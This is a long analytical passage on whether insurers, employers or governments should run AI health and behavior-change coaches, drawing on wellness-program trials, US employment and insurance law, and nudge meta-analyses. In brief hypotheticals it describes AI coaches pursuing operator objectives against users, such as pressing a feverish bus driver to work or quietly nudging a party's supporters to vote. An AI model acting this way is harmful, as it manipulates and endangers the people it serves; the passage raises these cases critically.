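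A discount gives people a reason to walk, but it also makes insurance relatively more expensive for people who cannot. A wheelchair user or a night-shift nurse may miss targets for steps or sleep however hard they try. Such pricing also affects what members can safely tell an AI coach. A man worried about his drinking might get useful help from a chatbot if he is honest with it. If his answers could raise his life insurance premium, he would have good reason to lie, and the chatbot would give him worse advice.

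Car insurance offers the best evidence that monitoring linked to price can change behavior. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large American insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let it record how they drove. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. Much of the improvement disappeared when monitoring ended, which suggests that it depended on the expected discount.

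Driving is an easier case than health. Drivers can brake more gently right away, and fewer crashes save the insurer money within months and protect other people on the road. Blood pressure responds more slowly and depends partly on genes and age. Better prediction can also undermine insurance. In the Wisconsin School of Business's *The Crystal Ball Paradox*, the economist Justin Sydnor points out that if an insurer could predict a loss with certainty, the premium would equal the loss and the customer would gain nothing. He would rather see insurers use the technology to prevent losses.

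The law removes part of this conflict in American health insurance. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers that sell to individuals and small businesses may vary premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use, so they cannot charge a customer more for inactivity recorded by a fitness tracker. Employer plans, however, can attach rewards or penalties to health targets. A separate federal law stops health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, but it does not cover life insurance. British private health insurers may base premiums on individual risk.

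Another rule, risk adjustment, moves money from plans with healthier members to plans with sicker ones. This reduces the profit from attracting the runners in the earlier example. But the formulas rely mainly on age, sex and diagnoses, so they treat two 40-year-old men with no diagnosis alike even if one runs daily and the other never exercises. An insurer can therefore still gain by attracting the runner. Risk adjustment can also weaken the reward for prevention. If coaching keeps a member from developing diabetes, the insurer avoids the cost of treatment but also loses the extra payment for a member with diabetes.

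These rules protect health insurance customers from the most obvious misuse of a coach's data, which is raising their premiums. They do much less for someone who uses the same coach through a life insurer. Life insurers may legally charge more for poor health, and they have a stronger financial interest than health insurers in keeping that person alive.

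## Should employers run them?

Most employers should not run behavior-change systems, though they have good reasons to pay for them. Employers gain when staff are healthy, they can give people time off to exercise or see a doctor, and many large American employers pay their workers' medical bills. But employers control their workers' wages and jobs, which makes a program hard to refuse. And in two large randomized trials of ordinary workplace wellness programs, researchers detected no improvement in measured health and no savings in medical costs.

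### The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study

Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, built a wellness program to test it. In July 2016 they offered 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign a $30 gift card for filling in a health survey, and 4,834 completed it. The researchers then invited 3,300 of them, chosen at random, to join the program. The other 1,534 could not join.

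The program, iThrive, resembled what large American employers commonly offer. It began with a health screening and an online questionnaire about habits. People who completed both could choose an activity each semester, such as tai chi, a weight-management class or help with quitting smoking. They could take part on paid time and earned a reward for each step. The researchers varied the rewards at random, so completing everything over two years paid between $50 and $650.

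Turnout was good for a program of this kind. In the first year, 56% of the people invited completed the screening and questionnaire, and 27% finished an activity in the fall.

Yet after a year Jones and colleagues found no significant effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes they examined, including medical spending, sick leave, promotions, gym visits and how people rated their own health. The two exceptions came from surveys. The invited group was about 4 percentage points more likely to report ever having had a health screening, and about 6 points more likely to believe that management made health and safety a priority. The second effect faded in the following year. Records covering 30 months showed no effect on spending, sick leave or careers either.

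Clinicians also took measurements such as weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs* (Reif, Chan and colleagues) found no significant effect after two years on any of these, on diagnoses or on the use of medical care. In the invited group, 92% had a regular doctor, compared with 86% of those not invited. Only about 36% of each group came to the final screening, so the measurements may not represent everyone.

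The trial is better evidence against large savings than against small ones. The program cost about $13 a month for each person invited, not counting paid time off. After limiting the influence of a few very large medical bills, the researchers estimated that the invitation raised medical spending by $17 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from a $21 saving to a $55 increase. That range includes the $13 saving that would cover the program's cost, but not the roughly $43 saving the program would have produced if it had matched the average in a widely cited 2010 review, $3.27 in medical costs saved for every dollar spent.

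### Savings that were there beforehand

Before the program started, employees who completed the Illinois screening had medical bills $1,384 a year lower than those of invited colleagues who did not complete it. They were also more likely to have entered a local running event and went to the campus gym more often.

A year later, participants cost about $1,650 a year less than nonparticipants, but most of that gap existed before the program began. The program had cost $271 per participant, so a consultant who compared the two groups only then could have reported six dollars saved for every dollar spent.

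Jones and colleagues carried out that comparison on their own data, then set it beside the randomized result.

| First-year outcome | Participants compared with nonparticipants | Same comparison, adjusted for known differences | Randomized estimate of the effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104* | +$52* |
| Gym visits per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | +0.8* |
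| Entered the local running event | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | −1.1 points* |
| Left the job | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.3 points* |

*\*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Adjusting for what the researchers knew about people beforehand, such as their age, pay, health and past spending, shrank the gap in medical spending by only a quarter. The adjustment could not account for the other reasons some people attend a screening and others don't.

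The randomized estimate avoids the problem by comparing everyone invited, including those who never came, with everyone in the other group. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of runners and reluctant people. The researchers then attributed any difference to those who took part. If the invitation had cut average spending by $6 a month and 60% of people had joined, the cut would have been $10 per participant. The actual estimate was an increase of $52, which may be due to chance, but even the 99% confidence interval excludes the $104 saving in the adjusted comparison.

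The consultant's method gave figures similar to those of older observational studies, which suggests that much of the older evidence reflected differences between people who joined and those who did not. The Illinois results for spending and absence rule out 94 of 112 earlier estimates. Selection bias cannot explain all of this, because the Illinois results also rule out 21 of the 22 estimates from earlier randomized trials. Publication bias may explain some of the rest, since the researchers calculated that studies without a significant result were about a third as likely to be published as those that found significant savings.

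Employers still buy programs based on the weaker kind of evidence. Vitality sells its AI product to employers by quoting a 180% return, which comes from comparing more engaged members with less engaged ones.

### Recruiting a cheaper workforce

Employers, like insurers, could save money by attracting or keeping people with low medical bills, even if nobody got healthier. Jones and colleagues worked out how large that effect would have to be.

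About 39% of eligible employees joined the study and 56% of those invited completed the screening, so roughly 22% of the whole workforce would take part. At $271 per participant, the program would cost about $59 per employee on the payroll. When someone who resembles a participant replaces someone who resembles a nonparticipant, the employer saves about $1,650 in medical costs and spends another $271 on the program, for a net gain of about $1,380. The employer would therefore recover the program's full cost if such replacements made up 4.3% of its workforce ($59 divided by $1,380), or 43 workers out of 1,000.

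The researchers found no sign that this happened because people stayed longer. About a fifth of the staff left within 30 months, whether or not they had been invited, and the 95% confidence interval rules out retention improving by more than 2.4 percentage points. The researchers could not test recruitment because everyone in the study already worked there.

If an AI system's objective is medical spending per employee, it scores equally well when a diabetic worker gets healthier and when she resigns.

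### The trial at BJ's Wholesale Club

Katherine Baicker and Zirui Song helped write the 2010 review that reported large savings. They later ran the other major trial, at BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores in the eastern United States. J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States* describes a workforce very different from a university's. About 84% of BJ's employees were paid by the hour, and full-time workers earned about $25,000 a year on average.

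*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019) reports the 18-month results of a trial in which 20 randomly chosen worksites received the program and 140 others did not. Assigning whole worksites allowed for coworkers influencing one another, which a trial that put colleagues in different groups could miss. Dietitians ran eight modules on topics such as nutrition, exercise and stress, and employees typically earned a $25 gift card for completing one.

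Employees at the program sites did better on two of 29 self-reported outcomes: 69.8% said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9% at the other sites, and 69.2% said they actively managed their weight, compared with 54.7%. But the groups did not differ significantly on any of ten clinical measures, including body mass index and blood pressure, or in medical spending, absence, job tenure or performance. Employees at the program sites may have been trying harder without much physical result so far. They may also have learned from the program which answers would look good.

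The researchers then extended the program to three years, 25 sites and 12 modules. MedCity News' *In another blow to workplace wellness programs, study finds no improvement* reports that employees at those sites still said they had better habits, but health, spending and absence again showed no significant difference. Baicker and Song concluded that a program might be worth having as a benefit that workers like, but they called the evidence that it saves money or treats chronic illness "underwhelming."

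### Would an AI coach do better?

A defender of AI coaching can answer that these programs were too weak for us to learn much from them. After 18 months, employees at the BJ's program sites had completed an average of 1.3 modules, and over three years only about 28% completed any. An AI coach could talk every day with a forklift driver who has diabetes about what she can eat on a 20-minute break. An app did about as well as human coaches in the diabetes prevention trial, so the idea is plausible.

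Some evidence also supports concentrating on people who are already ill. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, cites a 2014 study of PepsiCo by the research organization RAND. RAND concluded that employers can cut costs substantially by helping workers manage chronic diseases, but may save little by encouraging healthier lifestyles. However, RAND did not assign workers at random, so selection bias could affect that result too.

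Better targeting by an AI coach would not help people who never open it. The Illinois program tailored its advice somewhat, since its questionnaire produced a personal score card with recommended areas for improvement. Yet Jones and colleagues suspect that the people with the most to gain, such as smokers and those with high medical costs, turned the program down even when it paid them to join.

A convincing trial would randomly assign employees at several companies to an AI coach, an ordinary wellness program with the same rewards, or neither. Keeping the rewards equal would prevent researchers from mistaking the effect of a larger gift card for the effect of the AI. After two years, they would measure blood pressure and blood sugar in everyone assigned, including people who never installed the app. Because employees may participate for fear of seeming uncooperative, the researchers should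 also ask them in confidence whether they felt free to refuse.

Savings would be much harder to measure than health. Medical bills vary so widely that the Illinois trial, with claims records for about 3,200 people, could easily have missed a saving of $13 a month, the amount the program cost. At the same level of variation, a comparison of two groups would need about 60,000 employees for an 80% chance of detecting that saving, and few companies have that many. If a firm tests a coach on 500 volunteers and reports a return on investment, the figure mostly reflects noise and selection bias.

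### What employers want, and what they can do to people

A bus company might give its drivers an AI sleep coach. The drivers, the company and the passengers all benefit if the drivers sleep better. But the company also wants its routes covered, and if the coach's objective is fewer absences, it may learn to encourage a driver with a fever to come to work. As with a life insurer's coach, users also have a reason to lie, because a driver who admits to sleeping three hours could lose the shift and perhaps the job.

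The employer may also be causing the problem. Advice on bedtime routines does little for a driver who finishes at midnight and starts again at 6 a.m. Only the employer can change schedules, staffing and breaks, and having a coach makes it easier to delay those changes. Paid time for exercise or medical appointments is an advantage of workplace programs, but an employer can provide it without running the coach.

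How long an employer benefits from an employee's better health depends on how long the employee stays, which varies by job. At the University of Illinois, about 80% of staff were still there after 30 months. An insurer that keeps 80% of its members each year would have 57% left after the same period. Turnover is higher in retail. *Impact of Workplace Wellness on Health, Health Care, and Employment Outcomes* (Song and Baicker 2019) reports a three-year sample of more than 50,000 employees at BJ's, which had only about 26,000 at any one time. A chain with that much turnover has little financial reason to prevent a heart attack twenty years away.

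Employers can put financial pressure on workers to change their behavior. Federal health-insurance rules let them tie rewards or penalties worth up to 30% of the cost of coverage to health targets, which came to more than $5,000 a year for an average family policy in 2017. The same nominally voluntary program puts far more pressure on a cashier than on a professor, because even a $1,800 penalty is about 7% of a full-time BJ's worker's pay, compared with about 3% of the average salary in the Illinois study.

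Such penalties can move money between workers without improving anyone's health. Suppose 560 of a firm's 1,000 employees complete a screening and 440 don't. The firm adds $700 to the premium of each person who didn't and uses the $308,000 to give each person who did a $550 discount. The firm's own costs don't change. If its workforce resembles the one at Illinois, the money goes, on average, from people with higher medical bills to people with lower ones. About 28% of the nonparticipants there were in the lowest-paid quarter of staff, compared with 21% of participants. Very well-paid employees were also less likely to take part, but they could better afford the charge.

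### What makes a program voluntary?

Diment, an employee of the printing company Quad/Graphics, refused a health screening that involved a blood test. According to her lawsuit, her insurance then cost $34.81 more each week, or over $1,800 a year. The company describes the difference as a discount for employees who complete the screening and meet other conditions. The issue is whether an employee facing that difference in price has a free choice. *Discount Or Surcharge?* (2025), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that the label does not decide the case.

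Three sets of American rules bear on the answer, and they do not fit together well.

Health-insurance law is the most permissive. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bars health plans from charging people more because of their health, but makes an exception for wellness programs. Rules in the Federal Register (2013) raised the largest permitted reward for meeting a health target from 20% to 30% of the cost of coverage, and to 50% for programs against tobacco use. HIPAA sets no limit on rewards for just taking part, such as filling in a questionnaire. A plan that rewards people for meeting a target has to offer a reasonable alternative way to earn the reward, so a smoker might take a course instead.

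Disability law is stricter. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) generally prohibits employers from requiring medical exams or asking about disabilities unless the job makes it necessary. A health program may do both if participation is "voluntary," which the law does not define. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) bans collecting genetic information, including illnesses in an employee's family, with a similar exception. An employer can therefore comply with HIPAA's 30% limit and still violate the ADA or GINA.

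The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces both laws, has changed its position several times. In 2000 it said that a program was voluntary only if employers neither required participation nor penalized refusal. In 2016 it allowed rewards or penalties of up to 30% of the cost of an individual policy. AARP, an organization for older Americans, sued, arguing that people who could not afford a 30% increase in premiums would have to reveal medical information they wanted to keep private.

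In *AARP v. EEOC*, Bates (2017) ruled for AARP. The judge first had to decide whether anyone had suffered an injury that a court could remedy. One AARP member paid more for insurance because he would not give his employer medical information. The difference was only about 2% of premiums, but Bates held that it was enough to let the member challenge the whole rule. The court later struck down the 30% limits, effective January 2019, without setting new ones.

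In January 2021 the EEOC proposed to allow only token rewards for many programs that collect medical information. The agency's examples were a water bottle or a gift card of modest value, according to the HR Policy Association, an employers' group. The incoming Biden administration halted the proposal within weeks. At the end of 2025, according to Barnes & Thornburg, employers still had no percentage limit on rewards that they could rely on as safe under the ADA.

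Federal policy moved in employers' favor in August 2026, though on a different point. Groom Law Group's *Clearing the Air* (2026), from a firm that advises on employee benefits, reports more than 80 proposed class actions over extra premiums for tobacco users. If a smoker pays $60 a month extra and finishes a quitting course at the end of June, the plaintiffs say the plan owes her the $360 she has already paid as well as the lower price from July. Courts have disagreed. Three federal departments have announced that they will not take action against plans that lower the price after the course but don't refund earlier payments. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, quotes their view that plans "should have the freedom to establish innovative programs" that motivate people to improve their health.

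The Department of Labor's *FAQs about Affordable Care Act and Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (2026), which contain the new policy, interpret health-insurance law but do not define "voluntary" for the ADA or GINA. An employer that ties a large payment to an AI health coach still takes a legal risk, and its employees cannot easily tell whether they have a right to refuse without a financial penalty.

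### From a yearly screening to constant monitoring

Lawmakers wrote these rules with events such as blood tests and questionnaires in mind, but a wearable device can collect health data all day. The EEOC (2024) describes watches and rings that track workers' physical or mental condition, helmets that measure electrical activity in the brain, and location trackers. Other devices warn a worker of a nearby hazard or help with lifting.

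Whether employers should run these systems depends largely on who gets the information. A wristband that vibrates when a warehouse worker is overheating can protect her without alerting anyone else. If it also sends her heart rate to a supervisor, the supervisor may wonder whether she is ill, pregnant or working slowly.

Groom Law Group's *Wellness Programs Under Scrutiny in EEOC's New Wearable Devices Guidance* explains that an employer may be conducting a medical examination under the ADA when it uses wearables to collect information about employees' physical or mental condition. Directing employees to supply health information along with the device may also count as asking about disabilities. By that reasoning, a conversational coach could raise the same legal problem when it asks why someone has stopped exercising, because the answer may be depression. If the coach asks whether heart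 disease runs in the family, it is asking for genetic information as GINA defines it.

SHRM advises employers to leave outreach about chronic conditions to insurers or outside vendors, because of the duty to keep health information confidential. The bus company could follow that advice by paying for an independent sleep coach and receiving only group averages. In a depot with six drivers, though, people could still work out who lowered the average if they knew that one driver had a new baby.

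## Should governments run them?

Governments are well suited to run simple systems that remind people to do things they already mean to do, such as getting a vaccine. They have tested such reminders on millions of people and found small gains at very low cost. The case for a government AI that coaches someone for years is weaker, because there is less evidence that official messages change daily habits and because the state can also tax, fine and withhold benefits from the people it coaches.

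### What two nudge units achieved

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) provides the best record of government nudges. It collected all the trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States: the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the North American office of Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. The 126 trials that fit the paper's criteria covered 23 million people. In a typical trial, the unit rewrote a letter or an email, such as one encouraging members of the military to re-enroll in a retirement savings plan.

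The nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In comparable studies in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

Small samples explain much of the gap. The working-paper version of DellaVigna and Linos's *RCTs to Scale* (2020) reports that the median nudge went to 484 people in the academic studies and 10,006 in the government trials. Suppose a nudge really raises enrollment by 1.4 percentage points. In a typical academic study, the result would be statistically significant only if luck pushed the measured effect up to about 4.4 points. In a typical government trial, a measured effect of about 0.6 points would be enough. If researchers and journals discard most results that are not significant, the published average will be based largely on results that luck inflated.

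DellaVigna and Linos estimate that this selective publication accounts for about 70% of the difference between 1.4 and 8.7. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while the government units relied on mail and email.

The government figure is more trustworthy because the units recorded every trial, whatever the result, and gave researchers the full set. Academic papers had covered only 13% of the units' trials. Insurers and employers rarely show outsiders their failed trials.

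An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worth having. If a city improves a letter it already sends to a million households, an effect of that size means 14,000 more households respond, at about the same cost. The units could also do better than their average by keeping the best version from each trial. Defaults, the options that apply when a person does nothing, tend to have larger effects than letters, but institutional limits largely prevented the units from changing them.

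Officials who have read only the published studies may expect too much from a nudge. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect of the government trials, the median guess was 4 percentage points, while people who ran nudges professionally guessed 1.95. A health minister who expects 4 points might choose a reminder letter over a cash incentive that would have done more.

### Do nudges work on average?

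Researchers also disagree about whether nudges have any average effect. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 67th.

Two groups reanalyzed the same data with methods that estimate how many disappointing results are missing. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reports a corrected average effect of −0.01. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.04.

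| Subject | Average before correction | Average after correction | Bayes factor for no average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Health | 0.31 | 0.01 | 9.0 |
| Food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 0.48 | 0.01 | 4.4 |
| Finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 41.2 |

In the last column, the Bayes factor of 9 for health means that the results are nine times as probable if nudges have no average effect as they are if nudges have one. For all nudges together, the factor is close to 1, so the data favor neither explanation. The paper's title is therefore accurate, but "no evidence for nudging" does not mean "evidence that nudging fails." Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied in almost every category, so some nudges may work well even where the average is zero.

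The reply *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, September 2026) focuses on this variation. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction methods assume that the true effects follow a bell curve, and a bell curve centered near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones. The methods therefore imply that many harmful or counterproductive nudges were never published. But the published results would look the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few had large effects and hardly any backfired.

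Replication Index calculates that the nudges that truly work in the intended direction have an average effect of between 0.26 and 0.44. This is a fair answer to critics who think all the positive results are flukes. But the average leaves out the nudges that fail, so an official can't use it to predict the effect of the next letter. It is still a reason to test several letters and keep the most effective one.

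The statistical dispute is still open. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) estimate that p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the result becomes significant, may have offset as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication in the nudge data. A small adjustment can get a modest result published when journals would otherwise have rejected it and published only large ones.

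Other critics think the average is meaningless even if corrected. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object in *Meaningless Means #2* that such averages combine results that aren't comparable and include studies that don't test the question. One of the largest effects in the data collected by Mertens and colleagues came from a cafeteria where customers ate more when served bigger portions, which is of little use to a health agency evaluating its vaccination letters.

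The government trials avoid much of this dispute because they include the failures. Their average effect was small but clearly above zero. However, they mostly concern single tasks, such as signing a form or keeping an appointment. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 earlier reviews in which nudges had an average effect of 0.45 on environmental behavior and 0.33 on food choices before correction for small studies. The effect on health was 0.17 and could have been zero. One possible reason is that a diner chooses a meal once, while a patient has to take a pill every morning. The differences between these areas were not statistically reliable, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. If it is right, the success of government letters is little evidence that a coach could change daily habits.

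### People who were going to act anyway

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, give two further reasons why promising nudges disappoint. They examined 123 earlier trials, then followed up two large trials in which UCLA Health, a California hospital system, texted patients to encourage them to get a COVID-19 vaccine.

The messages worked less well for people who were already less inclined to get vaccinated, such as patients who had skipped their recent flu shots. A reminder does much more for someone who wants the vaccine but keeps forgetting to book it than for someone who doesn't want it. Across the 123 trials, nudges also had smaller effects on behaviors that few people adopted without a nudge. This fits the HPV vaccine studies, in which one chatbot succeeded where most parents were willing and another failed where most were not.

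The size of the effect also depended on where and when the researchers counted vaccinations. In the first UCLA trial, reminders raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. When the researchers counted vaccinations anywhere in California, the increase over the same four weeks was 1.0 point. After eight weeks it was 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

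For every 100,000 patients who got a reminder, UCLA Health gave about 2,800 more vaccinations in the first month. But roughly 1,800 of those would have happened at another provider that month, and nearly all the rest would have happened within another month. Getting vaccinated a few weeks sooner is valuable in a pandemic, but much less so when the vaccine protects people for decades.

These results show an advantage of public operators. A hospital that earns money from each vaccination has little reason to check whether its patients would otherwise have been vaccinated at a pharmacy. A health department wants people vaccinated no matter where they get the shot, and it often keeps the registry that records it. But the department can count vaccinations given elsewhere only because it holds records on everyone, including people who never joined its program.

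### Flu-shot texts and Facebook ads

Text messages about flu shots have undergone unusually large trials. In fall 2020, researchers and Walmart's pharmacies assigned nearly 700,000 patients to one of 22 messages or to no message. All 22 messages increased vaccination, according to *A guide to megastudies*. (A megastudy tests many approaches at once on the same outcome, which makes them easier to compare.)

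Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Text messaging reminders for influenza vaccine in primary care* reports a trial in 155 medical practices in England, with about 102,000 patients under 65 whose health put them at risk from flu. Practices in the texting group vaccinated 2.6 percentage points more of these patients, or one more person for every 38 they texted. The confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 5.3 points, so chance could explain the difference. *Use of Information and Communication Technology Strategies to Increase Vaccination Coverage*, a review of programs for older adults, found one text-message trial that raised vaccination by about five points, one that had no significant effect, and two that helped only certain groups or raised uptake of only certain vaccines.

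Some personalization may help. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* describes a trial of COVID-19 booster reminders with 3.66 million customers of the CVS pharmacy chain. One of the three best reminders proposed a day, time and location that matched the customer's previous vaccination, but the reminders differed only slightly in their effects. An AI system that wrote a new message for each customer would have to improve on a sentence that simple software can fill in from an appointment record.

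Advertising reaches far more people than texts do and affects each of them less. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) examines ads about COVID-19 vaccines that 174 public health organizations, including health ministries, international bodies and local nonprofits, placed on Facebook and Instagram. The organizations spent $39.4 million to reach 2.1 billion people, and tested the ads in 819 randomized experiments. The platform showed the ads to some users and not to others, then asked both groups a question about the vaccines.

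The ads raised the share of favorable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from 55.7%. That is about one in every 180 people reached, or 11.6 million people influenced in total, at a cost of $3.41 each.

The researchers also estimated a cost of $5.68 for each additional vaccination, but this figure is much less certain. They had no vaccination records for the people who saw the ads, so they inferred about 0.6 additional vaccinations for each person influenced from a correlation across American counties between the share of favorable answers and the vaccination rate. Counties with favorable views may also differ in politics, age and access to clinics, so changing someone's answer may not have the same effect. The ads most improved people's knowledge of how to get vaccinated, which rose by 1.23 points. They had no detectable average effect on willingness to get the vaccine.

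Even if the true cost were five times the estimate, it would be about $28, still below the $49 and $68 that two other studies estimated for Ohio's vaccine lottery. Three of the four researchers had financial ties to Meta, which owns both platforms, and one of them was an employee who held its stock.

### Step challenges, reward apps and a chatbot

A few governments have gone beyond reminders and tried to coach whole populations. Singapore has gone furthest, with the National Steps Challenge, which its Health Promotion Board started in 2015. Residents get free step trackers and can exchange points for shopping vouchers. An evaluation of almost 700,000 participants, published in 2022, found that they walked over 1,500 more steps a day during the challenge than before it. The increase is large, but the evaluation had no randomized comparison group.

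In 2023, Singapore added Healthier SG, which invites older residents to enroll with one family doctor and agree on a health plan. The plan can include screenings, vaccinations and changes in diet or exercise. More than a million people had enrolled by the end of 2024. Enrolled residents get the state's advice from a doctor who knows them, and those who don't enroll can keep seeing doctors as before.

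A government-funded program can end quickly, as one in Canada did. People who walked or answered health quizzes using the Carrot Rewards app earned loyalty points they could spend on things like movies and flights. A private company ran the app, and federal and provincial governments supplied much of the money. A 12-week study of about 32,000 users in two provinces found that they took an average of only about 116 more steps a day, roughly a minute of walking. The app had more than a million users when it shut down in June 2019 for lack of funding. Another company later bought and relaunched it.

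The app became more expensive as more people used it, because each active user earned points that somebody had to buy. Any savings on heart disease would have come decades later and gone to provincial health budgets. Canadian governments expect to pay for their residents' health care for life, but that was not enough to keep the program going for four years.

In April 2024, the World Health Organization, which answers to its member governments, introduced S.A.R.A.H., a chatbot that discusses subjects such as exercise, stress and quitting tobacco in eight languages. The organization warned that the chatbot's answers might be inaccurate, and reporters soon found some that were out of date or wrong. A wrong answer from a public health agency can do more damage than the same answer from a startup, because people have more reason to believe the agency.

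US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted every American to use a wearable device within four years and planned a large advertising campaign. In a campaign like this, the government promotes behavior-change systems that private companies operate. The companies would gain customers and data whether or not anyone's health improved.

### A lifelong payer with short budgets

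In theory, a government has the best financial reason of any operator to invest in prevention, because it comes closest to the lifelong payer that gained from the $300 coaching program in the insurance example. (In the United States, Medicare is also experimenting with paying technology companies according to patients' results.)

Government is not a single payer, however. If an American city paid for the coaching, most of the savings would go to private insurers and later to Medicare, and the city's budget would show only the cost. Carrot Rewards had this problem and a second one: the officials who approve a program face elections within a few years, and voters don't see the heart attacks it prevents.

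Governments also pay pensions, so, like annuity insurers, they pay more when people live longer. A government that wanted only to save money might prefer a system that kept people healthy until retirement and did little for their health afterward. Most citizens would find this repellent and few politicians would defend it, but an objective built into software can go unnoticed, so nobody has to defend it. A public operator should count years of healthy life as well as money saved.

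Stebbins and Perakslis (2025), in *Behavioral Economics Megastudies are Necessary to Make America Healthy*, propose that federal agencies fund a permanent platform for testing health messages on a large group of volunteers, but that a private body run it. They describe two large federal health research programs as slow and bureaucratic, and they doubt that insurers have a real incentive to encourage healthy habits. Under their proposal, participants could withdraw at any time and have their data deleted.

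Proponents of private management are probably right that a volunteer would worry less if the agency that pays for the research could not look up individual answers. But they give little evidence that private management would be faster. The two nudge units that DellaVigna and Linos studied worked with government agencies and completed 165 trials on 37 million people in about four and a half years.

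### What else the state can do to the people it coaches

Someone who receives housing benefit can ignore a walking app from a private company without losing anything, but the same app is harder to ignore when it comes from the office that pays the benefit. This is true even if the office promises that their answers won't affect their payments, because they can't easily verify the promise and a later government could break it.

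The danger grows when agencies share data. People already have reason to lie to a coach that reports to their insurer or employer, and a government has more ways to act on what they say. A driver may not mention a seizure if the transport department can read the conversation and take away his license. Immigrants without legal status may avoid the coach if they suspect the police can see where they live.

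Government systems are also hard to leave. The state keeps a person's tax, school and medical records even if she deletes its app, and she can't switch to another government without moving abroad.

Another risk is that a governing party could use the system to help win an election, since the system has learned which messages get each person to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots were best at getting existing supporters to act, which is also what a campaign needs on polling day. The party could have the health coach remind people to vote only in districts where the party was strong. The coach would not have to discuss politics, and every message would look like a harmless public service.

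Elections, courts and a free press can restrain such abuses, and a legislature can debate a coaching program in public before it starts. Private operators face fewer such checks. But the checks are weakest where a government is most likely to misuse the system, because a government that ignores its courts will also ignore its privacy rules. Legislators should consider what the next government could do with the records, as well as whether they trust the present one.

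A government can limit these risks by keeping its programs narrow. A vaccination reminder needs only a phone number and a vaccination record. A long-term AI coach needs far more personal data, so its operator should be a body that can refuse demands for individual records from the benefits office, the police and ministers.

### Do nudges take the place of taxes and regulation?

The behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who once worked on nudges themselves, have a broader objection. They argue in a paper that behavioral research has led governments to treat social problems as the failings of individuals (which they call the "i-frame") when the causes lie in the system of laws, prices and institutions (the "s-frame"). People gain weight partly because companies sell cheap, heavily advertised junk food almost everywhere. An app that helps people resist junk food doesn't change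 its price, advertising or availability.

Chater and Loewenstein think such programs achieve little and can also do harm. Companies that would lose money from regulation have an interest in directing attention toward individual choices. The oil company BP, for example, helped popularize the idea of a personal "carbon footprint." Politicians may also prefer a cheap nudge to a tax that will anger voters. In experiments by Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho, people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge toward green electricity.

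Sunstein and Thaler both replied to the paper. They argue that governments can use nudges and taxes together, and that giving up a useful nudge will not produce a tax that the legislature doesn't want. Britain had a nudge unit for years and still introduced a tax on sugary drinks in 2018. In the carbon tax experiments, the nudge reduced support for the tax much less when researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, so the harm came largely from people expecting too much of the nudge rather than from the nudge itself. Nobody knows how often a nudge has displaced a law, because it is hard to count laws that were never passed.

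The evidence on energy and the environment gives Chater and Loewenstein some support. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalyzed 144 results from 91 field studies of programs that used no money or rules to change household behavior. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was zero, though a version of the analysis with fewer kinds of correction was inconclusive. The researchers recommend that climate policy shift its focus to incentives and structural obstacles. Their data cannot show that this would work better, because the studies did not include incentives or regulation.

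A broader comparison suggests that whether a program targets individuals or the system around them is a poor guide to how well it works. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviewed meta-analyses of both kinds of program. Among programs aimed at individuals, giving people knowledge changed behavior least and building habits changed it most, while among those aimed at people's social and legal surroundings, legal sanctions had the least effect and better access had the most. A government that replaced its health coach with a fine could change behavior less and cause more resentment.

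Better access helps only if it removes an obstacle that people have. In the CVS trial, offering customers a free ride to and from the pharmacy did not measurably increase the effect of the reminders. Most of those customers had been vaccinated before and presumably knew how to get there.

An AI coach could help a government find out what keeps people from doing what they had planned, because people tell the coach their reasons. Suppose 4,000 residents of one district tell a city's walking coach that they stay in after dark because the streets have no lights. Software designed to increase step counts would just send them a different message. An insurer or app company that read the replies could do little more, but the city could put up streetlights.

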